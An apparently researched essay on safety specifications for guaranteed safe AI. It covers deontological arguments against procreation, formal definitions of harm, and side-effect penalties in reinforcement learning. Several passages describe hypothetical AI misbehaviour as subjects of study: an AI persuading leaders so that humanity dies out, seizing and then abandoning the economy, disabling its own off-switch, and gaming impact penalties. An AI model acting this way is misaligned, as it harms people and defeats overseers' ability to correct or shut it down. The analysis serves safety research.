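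One argument uses the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. This principle explains why a doctor may not kill one patient to save another. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. On this argument, causing the pain counts as harming and causing the pleasure as benefiting. If a harmful act is permissible only when its benefits are far greater than its harms, and the pleasures of an ordinary life are not far greater than its pains, then having a child is wrong.

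If harms count ten times as much as benefits, even a life with five units of pleasure for every unit of pain has a negative value (5 − 10 = −5). The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but weighting harms this heavily makes that premise unnecessary. If harms counted only twice as much, the same life would have a value of +3. D'Alessandro considers lowering the weight on harms in this way, but observes that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the less the theory differs from one that simply seeks good outcomes.

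The other argument does not depend on weights. Many theories hold that nobody may impose a serious harm on a person without that person's consent. Every life includes serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born. People who never come into existence have no rights, so remaining childless wrongs no one. Having children is therefore impermissible, and humanity can fully respect the rule only by dying out. People would presumably reject any principle with this result, but D'Alessandro replies that an AI certain of its principles might consider their refusal unreasonable and disregard it, even under a theory based on agreement.

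An AI with these beliefs might only refuse to help anyone have children. D'Alessandro gives two reasons why it might do more. First, it could expect people to use it later to create vast numbers of new beings, for instance by settling other planets, and could act now to stop itself from taking part. Some versions of deontology allow breaking a rule once to avoid breaking it many times later, and ten billion people are very few compared with the number of future beings at stake. Second, it could reasonably prefer a world in which everyone follows the rule, and try to persuade people to stop having children.

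This objection to a partial specification is weaker than it first appears. D'Alessandro is criticising an AI that bases nearly all its decisions on a moral theory, whereas φ only excludes certain policies, and a system that meets φ needn't hold any view about procreation. If $Q$ implies "don't kill everyone", no policy of extermination can pass, and forced sterilisation would violate people's boundaries. D'Alessandro also argues that safety should take priority over moral alignment when the two conflict and the danger is great enough, which is close to what advocates of guaranteed safe AI believe.

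But he doubts that adding absolute prohibitions is enough to make an AI safe. Almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on every such chance would forbid almost everything. A threshold, such as permitting any act that is safe with a probability of at least 0.9999, allows the AI to act. But it doesn't rank the acts it forbids, and an AI forced to choose between a thousand deaths and extinction should choose the thousand deaths.

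davidad's features do better here because they have degrees. A thousand deaths might score −1,000 and extinction about −8 billion. That settles the choice when a single feature is at stake, but not when two features disagree. Kolly and Segerie expect the features to conflict most of the time, so that the people affected would have to bargain over them. If so, the hypothesis is in some trouble, since its third condition requires that an AI can keep all of them at 0 together.

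D'Alessandro's argument also suggests that a world with no people could satisfy a badly written φ. Suppose one feature is minus the number of people who die by violence in the next two centuries. An empty world would score 0, the highest possible score. It would also vacuously satisfy "everyone has enough to live on", as in the empty-list example, because there would be no one to go without.

An AI would lower its score if it wiped out humanity by killing people, but it might avoid that penalty by using persuasion. D'Alessandro thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI would only have to convince a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce the rest. He adds that honest argument is hard to distinguish from manipulation when one side is superhumanly good at arguing. If people were persuaded to stop having children, humanity would die out without anyone dying by violence or anything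 crossing anyone's skin, and "Don't kill everyone" would still be satisfied. So φ has to protect the future of humanity as well as each person alive today. Requiring a minimum population would prevent this particular failure, but someone had to notice the failure before they could add that requirement.

### Whether a finite list can be enough

Some critics doubt that any finite list of prohibitions can ensure human survival. An AI could take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Billions would starve, although the AI had never touched anyone. D'Alessandro mentions an AI that lawfully acquires a large share of the resources civilisation depends on and refuses to sell them at prices people can afford.

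A finite sentence can cover infinitely many cases, as "the output is a permutation of the input" does for every possible list, so finiteness alone isn't the obstacle. But there may be no such sentence for survival, in which case whoever writes φ would have to keep adding clauses as they thought of new disasters. It is mildly encouraging that both examples above call for the same addition, guaranteed access to resources, which was already part of davidad's $Q$. One can also say that an AI violates a boundary when it withdraws support it had promised, because it takes something from people. But "boundary" then means whatever people are entitled to, and the Markov blanket no longer defines it.

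A comment on davidad's 2022 post suggests a way to avoid listing hazards. It restates part of the plan as the search for a theorem that a certain policy puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and has no other high-level effect. That last condition covers dangers that nobody has listed, but a proof can't exclude an effect that the world model $m$ can't describe. The shorter specification therefore relies on a more complete $m$, and hazards missing from $m$ remain a separate problem.

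davidad also planned to look for holes before deploying anything. His design includes AI systems that help people to express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of these would search for trajectories that satisfy the current specification but that people would strongly disapprove of. The AI that takes over the economy and then abandons it is exactly what such a search should find. People would then repair φ and search again.

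This is probably the best answer to the doubt about finite lists, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee everything at the start. But it works only if the search for bad trajectories is at least as good as the later search for a policy. The strawberry comment notes that a system able to find such a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the first search is weaker, it may miss violations that the second will find, just as a small test would have missed them among the million plans.

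### A stopgap that has to last

davidad presents $Q$ as a temporary measure. He doesn't mind the charge that it avoids the central problem of alignment, if that means building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He says he would prefer AI that people could trust as they trust a virtuous person, but fears that nobody will know how to build it in time. Until then, he believes, humanity can get by without putting very much of human values into its machines.

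How long $Q$ would have to last therefore matters, and the answers range from weeks to decades. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about finding features that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. In his own post, he wrote that the founders might set the time limit for the main AI policy at "some number of decades". Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI would have great influence over the world throughout.

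A specification that is safe enough for a month can easily be far too risky for 30 years, because the risk accumulates. Suppose that each week there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something φ leaves out leads to disaster. The total risk is then about 0.4 per cent over four weeks and about 79 per cent over 30 years. The weekly figure is invented, and it would fall if people kept improving φ or rise if the system kept finding new ways to do its task.

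The plan deals with this by keeping each commitment short. A reward that turns negative after a set time acts as a kind of shutdown timer, because it gives an AI a reason to stop. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the high-level AI might run for a week at a time and the narrow systems below it for a minute. People could delete the high-level policy and start again if they disliked the results. This resembles the regular revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found could work when the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

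A timer stops the AI but doesn't undo what it has built. davidad's plan includes an initial period in which the AI constructs infrastructure on a planetary scale, and people might depend on that infrastructure long before they discovered what was wrong with it. The job may also have no natural end, since an AI that protects the world from other dangerous AI can't be shut down after a week if the danger remains. A sceptical commenter on Kolly and Segerie's essay understood the plan as a stable end state because it offered no way to have AI safely do the research that would replace it. If that is right, $Q$ has to be good enough for as long as people need to do that research without such help.

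In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* reported a change to the Safeguarded AI programme, which davidad directed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme had dropped a funding round for specialised AI because frontier models were improving so fast. It would broaden its mathematical tools instead, and might demonstrate them on a formally verified firewall. In May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme would therefore put the £18 million it had saved into tools and concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. A firewall needs only a level 3 specification, so even a perfect firewall would be little evidence for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

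## Defining harm so that it can be proved absent

"The AI harms nobody" seems like the kind of partial specification that advocates need, because it is easy to understand and leaves out most of what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues use it as an example of a safety specification, suggesting that people may want an AI never to take an action that could plausibly cause a human to be harmed. A verifier can't check this until somebody defines harm mathematically. The definition has to separate what an action did to someone from what would have happened to them anyway. A list of bad outcomes can't do this, because patients die even in hospitals where nobody does anything wrong.

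### Causal models

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difficulty by comparing two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half the people who get it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients live, so a specification about death rates can't distinguish the two. But doctors would choose treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

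The difference shows up in a causal model, which has a variable for each relevant fact and an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. Chance sets the variables that have no causes within the model. Here there are three, all independent: whether a patient is robust enough to recover untreated (probability 0.5), resistant to treatment 1 (0.4) and allergic to treatment 2 (0.2). An untreated patient lives if robust. A patient on treatment 1 lives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 lives if not allergic.

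A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. To find it, we keep the patient's hidden facts the same, change the treatment and solve the equations again. Anyone who dies on treatment 1 was resistant and not robust, and so would have died untreated too. But treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, who would have lived without it. They make up 10 per cent of all patients (0.5 × 0.2).

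### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, the definition of harm that philosophers most widely accept. It holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Without it" is vague, so Richens and colleagues compare the action with a chosen default action $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. Let $U$ be the utility of the person affected, a number for how good things are for them. Leaving out the patient's background, which the full formula includes, the harm done by an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$ is

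$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The formula weights each of its possible values $y^*$ by how probable it is, given what actually happened, and counts a loss only where the default would have turned out better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, $b$. Averaging over outcomes then gives the expected harm and benefit of an action before anyone takes it, and Richens and colleagues prove that

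$$\mathbb E[U\mid a]-\mathbb E[U\mid\bar a]=\mathbb E[b\mid a]-\mathbb E[h\mid a].$$

If living is worth 1 and dying 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both are 0.3 better than no treatment, so an AI that maximised expected utility would be indifferent between them. To make it prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is how averse the AI is to causing it. A safety specification could instead limit expected harm to, for example, 0.01, which would allow treatment 1 and forbid treatment 2.

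Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice that should return $100 on average but could do much better or worse. The assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, because variance includes losses in the same way whether the assistant or the market causes them. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

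Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to the results of randomised trials. They took no drug as the default. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Near the top of the dose-response curve, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the drug's effect by 0.2 per cent, or cut the harm by 90 per cent while reducing the effect by 2 per cent.

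The model's published parameters imply that the best dose improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on a standard scale and has an expected harm of only about 0.005 points. That is why it takes a $\lambda$ as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 milligrams. The harm figure assumes that the part of each patient's trial outcome that the model doesn't explain would have been the same at any dose, so that it cancels out. If that part changed with the dose, more patients would do worse on the drug than without it.

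### Harm compared with a default utility

The default in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, is a level of utility, $d$, and not an action. On their definition, an action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms someone if there is an alternative action $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that

1. $u(o)<d$, and
2. $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o)<u(o')$.

So an agent harms a person only if the person ends up below the default and the agent had an alternative that would have left the person better off. Without the second condition, a surgeon who gave an incurable patient some relief would count as harming the patient, who would still be below the default of good health.

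Joseph Halpern also co-wrote the paper that introduced guaranteed safe AI. In an appendix to it, Dalrymple and colleagues take this definition as "an appealing starting point", but admit that covering people's utilities and the later effects of an event in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

The two definitions give different results for the treatments. Suppose the default utility is that of survival, and the doctor can give treatment 1, treatment 2 or neither. Patients who are resistant to treatment 1, not robust and not allergic to treatment 2 die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. The second definition counts these patients, who are 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, of the total, as harmed by treatment 1. By a similar calculation, treatment 2 also harms 16 per cent, so the treatments are again equal. Richens and colleagues object that people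 normally call a drug that works less well than another less effective, not harmful. If the model leaves out the other treatment, so that the only alternative is to do nothing, the figures return to 0 and 10 per cent.

### Three difficult cases

The first case is preemption, in which something else would have done the same damage anyway. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues give a version in which a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when nearby rebels were about to kill everyone in it.

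Preemption creates a loophole in a safety proof. If φ only limits how much worse off people are than under the default, an AI may do any terrible thing that the world model predicts somebody else would otherwise do. Beckers and colleagues close the loophole with a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. The cannonball did not actually kill anybody. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper simplifies causation to a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, while noting that the real definition is more complicated. Under the simplified version, the drone harms nobody, so a specification would need the full definition.

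But holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to save him, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, the soldier would have lived had the officer tried, and the officer therefore counts as having harmed him.

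Richens and colleagues handle preemption by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its results. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, they count the direct effect of Alice's theft and ignore its effect on Eve. But someone has to choose the paths, and they use two more stories to show how hard that is. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues think that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice, in the sense that matters, did not. They get these answers by counting only the direct effect in the first story and the total effect in the second. A verifier could not work out from the equations which effect to count.

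The second case is failure to help, which philosophers call the omission problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet few people would say Batman harmed him. Both definitions can give this answer through the choice of default, since Robin had no claim to the clubs. If Robin had paid for them in Batman's shop, the default would be that he gets them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a customer who leaves no tip. This plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, even though the causal model and the utilities are the same in both places.

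In the third case, Veronica saves Betty from drowning by grabbing her arm, and breaks it. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, Veronica did no harm if the default action is to leave Betty in the river, because Betty would have been worse off. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Veronica did no harm if she could only break the arm or let Betty drown. If she could have pulled Betty out without breaking her arm, she did harm if the default utility is that of being saved uninjured, but not if it is that of drowning.

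A self-driving car raises the same issue with higher stakes. The car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its driver, Bob. It had eight seconds to act, and its manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten to take over, so the model includes only two actions: hit the fence or do nothing. Beckers and colleagues call the result harm, because one can hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the vehicle, but not "strict" harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting him as a third action, and he is right, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues try only to clarify what the dispute is about. A safety proof, however, requires someone to settle it before the verifier runs, and a manufacturer who lists the possible actions has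 a reason to leave some out.

### Whether to give up the concept of harm

Bradley drew a more radical conclusion from such cases. In a 2012 paper that Beckers and colleagues quote, he called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. According to de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, he thought the counterfactual comparative account was the most plausible one available but fatally flawed because of omission and preemption. He also proposed seven tests for any theory of harm. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds five of them unobjectionable, including the requirement that the theory fit the data.

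Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account against Bradley. Its main rival defines harming as causing someone to be in a bad state, and *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither account is true. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, proposes that people suffer harm when they lose well-being over time or when they are in a state of ill-being. This removes the need for a counterfactual default, but it explains what it is to be harmed, not what it is to harm someone, so the people who write φ would still have to define when the AI was responsible.

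Bradley's conclusion matters less for a specification than for moral theory, because φ doesn't have to capture the meaning of "harm" as long as it rules out what people fear. An engineer could take his advice and write separate rules about deaths, injuries and lost property. But the counterexamples would still apply, because a rule against causing deaths would need a way to determine whether the drone caused one.

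### Three treatments for tuberculosis

A newer objection concerns choices among more than two actions. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, subtitled *A Counter-argument*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. There are six possible outcomes, which Sawant and Stensrud score from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and three options:

| Outcome and score | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
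|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud measure harm by the share of patients who would do worse on a new treatment than on the current one. Strong antibiotics would leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment, and the rest better off. Weak antibiotics would leave between a third and a half worse off than strong ones. So a doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics would leave between two thirds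 and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment, so the same rule would lead the doctor back to no treatment.

This happens because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues does measure the size of each loss, and it rates all three options equally good if the scores are used as utilities and harm and benefit are weighted equally. The cycle also depends on the default changing each time the doctor switches. If the default is always no treatment, strong antibiotics do at least as well as the default, weak ones do worse, and there is no cycle.

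Even in the formula of Richens and colleagues, the choice of default can determine which treatment a doctor picks. An action never does harm compared with itself, so the default always has an expected harm of zero. In this example, any change of treatment would make some patients worse off and some better off, with no gain on average. A doctor with any harm aversion ($\lambda>0$) would therefore keep whichever treatment was the default.

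Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call an interventionist definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility compared with the current one:

$$\mathbb E[U\mid a]<\mathbb E[U\mid\bar a].$$

Each treatment gets a single number, so comparisons can't form a cycle. A randomised trial can also estimate these averages directly. On the scores above, none of the three options is harmful compared with another.

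The interventionist definition uses only the average outcome, so it ignores whether a treatment saves some patients by killing others. Treatment 2 in the earlier example saves forty patients in a hundred who would have died, but kills ten who would have lived. Treatment 1 saves thirty and kills nobody. Under this definition neither treatment counts as harmful, because more patients live overall with either one. Many people want "do no harm" to mean that one may not sacrifice some patients for others, and this definition can't express that.

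The order of the treatments also depends heavily on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics are best, with an average of 6, followed by weak ones with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes the same way, and Sawant and Stensrud state that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any order of the three treatments.

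### What a trial cannot observe

Another drawback of counterfactual harm is that no experiment can measure it directly. A trial gives each patient one treatment, so researchers never see how the same patient would have done on the other. Suppose 100 people take treatment 2 and 20 die, while 50 of 100 similar people die untreated. If the 20 would all have died anyway, the treatment harmed nobody. If they would all have lived, it harmed 20. The results fit either case, because the trial gives only the distribution of outcomes under each option. Counterfactual harm depends on the joint distribution, meaning how often each pair of outcomes belongs to the same person.

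The data do set limits. Richens and colleagues use the bound

$$P(\text{lives untreated, dies treated})\le\min\{P(\text{lives untreated}),\,P(\text{dies treated})\},$$

which is 20 per cent here. They point out that putting the upper bound in place of the true harm is enough to guarantee a given degree of harm aversion. That would make a sound conservative specification, but it is costly. The bound is 20 per cent for treatment 1 too, so a limit of 1 per cent on harm would now forbid both treatments, even though one of them is harmless.

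Knowing more about the patients can help. If the trial also tested everyone for the allergy, the results would show that all allergic patients die on treatment 2 and half of them live without it. That would fix the harm of treatment 2 at exactly 10 per cent. Sawant and Stensrud expect such measurements to help less when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Another option is to assume how a person's outcomes under two actions are related, and see how much the assumption matters. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a system to make a series of decisions that lead to high average outcomes and harm few people. When outcomes follow a bell curve, their formula for the share of people harmed depends on the correlation between a person's two outcomes, which can't be estimated from the data. Suppose one action is one point better on average, and outcomes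 under each action have a standard deviation of one point. The formula then puts the share harmed at 1 per cent if the correlation is 0.9, 24 per cent if it is zero and 30 per cent if it is −0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions hold.

This matters for the world model in guaranteed safe AI. The probabilities that $m$ supplies are enough to calculate interventionist harm. They are enough for counterfactual harm only if the state includes the hidden facts about each person, such as robustness and allergies, that settle how they would respond to every action. Since $m$ may return a set of possibilities, a modeller could include every joint distribution that fits the data and require φ to hold for all of them, at the cost described above. (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI's own internal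 model instead, which reveals what the AI expects but not whether it is right.)

Both sides rely on the fact that environments can produce identical data but differ in how much harm an action does. An objective that depends only on actions and their outcomes therefore can't be right in all of them. Richens and colleagues used this to prove that, for any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which an AI that maximises it will do needless harm, even if it can retrain. (The theorem assumes that people's utility depends at least partly on outcomes.) Richens and colleagues conclude that safe AI must reason about counterfactuals, while Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors shouldn't choose treatments by a quantity that data can't determine.

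Whether a safety proof should limit counterfactual harm probably depends on how well people understand the mechanism. Engineers can often calculate what a braking system would have done in the same situation, so limiting counterfactual harm is reasonable there. Nobody can do this for the effects of a new policy on an economy, so a proof of low counterfactual harm would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions.

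### The value judgements that remain

A definition of harm spares people from describing everything they want, but it requires a utility function, which Richens and colleagues use to represent all of a person's preferences about the outcomes in the model. In a large enough model, that function would be $W$ for that person. A specification limited to death and injury requires less, though it still needs a way to weigh a broken arm against drowning. Forbidding each kind of damage separately would avoid that comparison, but φ would then forbid Veronica's rescue.

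The choice of default depends on what people are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose AI reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall but misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the AI's reading with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the AI is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results the same policy could have produced. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was harm. Beckers and colleagues think the same is true of many disputes about euthanasia, and they regard the freedom to choose a default as a strength of their definition. That freedom is useful for clarifying such disputes, but in a proof it means that whoever sets the default can decide the result. An AI that acts many times also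 needs a rule for how the default changes.

Someone also has to decide whose utility counts and who measures it. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility, but suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the right one to use. An AI that used its own view of what was good for people could override their wishes in the same way and report no harm. The weight given to future generations is another choice, and D'Alessandro's argument about procreation shows how much can depend on it.

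*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) leaves these decisions to people and does not adopt a mathematical definition of harm. Designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the system considers several interpretations to err on the side of caution. It measures the risk an answer adds compared with giving no answer. Designers don't have to choose one formula, but it is harder to tell from the description exactly what the system will refuse to do.

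When an action affects many people, φ must also combine their harms. The simplest way is to add up the expected harm to each person, but Beckers and colleagues think this is not always appropriate. If φ limits the total, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each of a thousand people counts the same as certain death for one person the AI has singled out.

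## Choosing the baseline for an agent that acts over time

A doctor who chooses a treatment makes one decision, so a definition of harm needs only one default for comparison. A household robot makes thousands of small decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. To measure how much the robot has changed the world, someone has to choose a baseline, which is the course of events to compare with what happened.

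Most of the work on this choice comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers wanted agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list every possible side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

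$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the world would be in under the baseline. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot can break the eggs it needs for an omelette if the reward outweighs the penalty, and the penalty can still deter it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

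### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid-world restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes takes the sushi off the belt, a behavior called interference. A more powerful AI with the same baseline would have a reason to prevent any lasting change, including changes that people were making on purpose.

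The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so every later step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its points, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Undoing one's own effects is called offsetting.

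*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

In its simplest form, this baseline doesn't capture delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the baseline includes the broken vase. The usual fix is to run two simulations of the future, called inaction rollouts. One starts after the action and the other after doing nothing, and the agent stays inactive from then on in both. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for dropping it.

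### Measuring change by lost options

The deviation measure also matters. One candidate, unreachability, is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. In a third grid, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest path by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path by pushing it aside. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes about the same penalty, and the agent takes the shortest path.

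Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many options the agent has destroyed:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the undiscounted version, in a deterministic world, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent can reach $y$ from $x$ and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it also falls as the number of steps needed grows. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable under the baseline. If 95 remain reachable after the agent pushes the box aside, and 40 after it pushes the box into the corner, the undiscounted penalties are 0.05 and 0.6.

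Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some extra reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and the agent pays for changing its ability to earn them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent could expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

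The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 but found that five were enough. They reason that breaking expensive equipment affects the ability to pursue many goals, probably including the correct one that the designers failed to write down. If this worked in general, it would protect things that φ omits without anyone having to name them.

### Results in small grid worlds

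In a later version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried each measure with each baseline:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Only unreachability passed | All passed | All passed |
| Save the vase for good | All passed | Most versions failed | All passed |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility passed |

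Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed the vase test with the inaction baseline, provided it counted only losses. An agent that has saved a vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options and faces no penalty that it could avoid by breaking the vase.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. An agent using attainable utility preservation passed all five with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. It disabled the switch and stopped the pallet when its baseline was the starting state, and it put the vase back when it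 used the inaction baseline.

Another version penalised the agent only for losing abilities, and the agent disabled the off-switch. An agent that stays on can pursue more goals than one that is off, so disabling the switch counted as a gain and was not penalised. Penalising gains as well as losses solves this, but it also discourages useful improvements.

These are early results from tiny worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ for each test by checking which value scored best on the designers' true preferences. In practice nobody has that score, which is why designers want a penalty. The weight matters a great deal. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent with the weight $\lambda$ above 1 never finished by reaching the goal, because finishing also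 ended its chance of pursuing every other goal.

An agent may also be able to manipulate the comparison. Suppose the only extra goal is to press a red button, and a robot that has no plan to move towards the button first locks itself out of doing so. It is penalized once for the lock. While the lock holds, the robot can walk about without much changing how soon it could press the button, so its later penalties are smaller.

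*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, relative to a baseline in which the plant isn't running. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, someone has to say which changes are bad, and that judgement can be wrong in the same way as the original reward.

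### A door left open

Krakovna and colleagues also recommended the stepwise baseline at first, but later changed their advice. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

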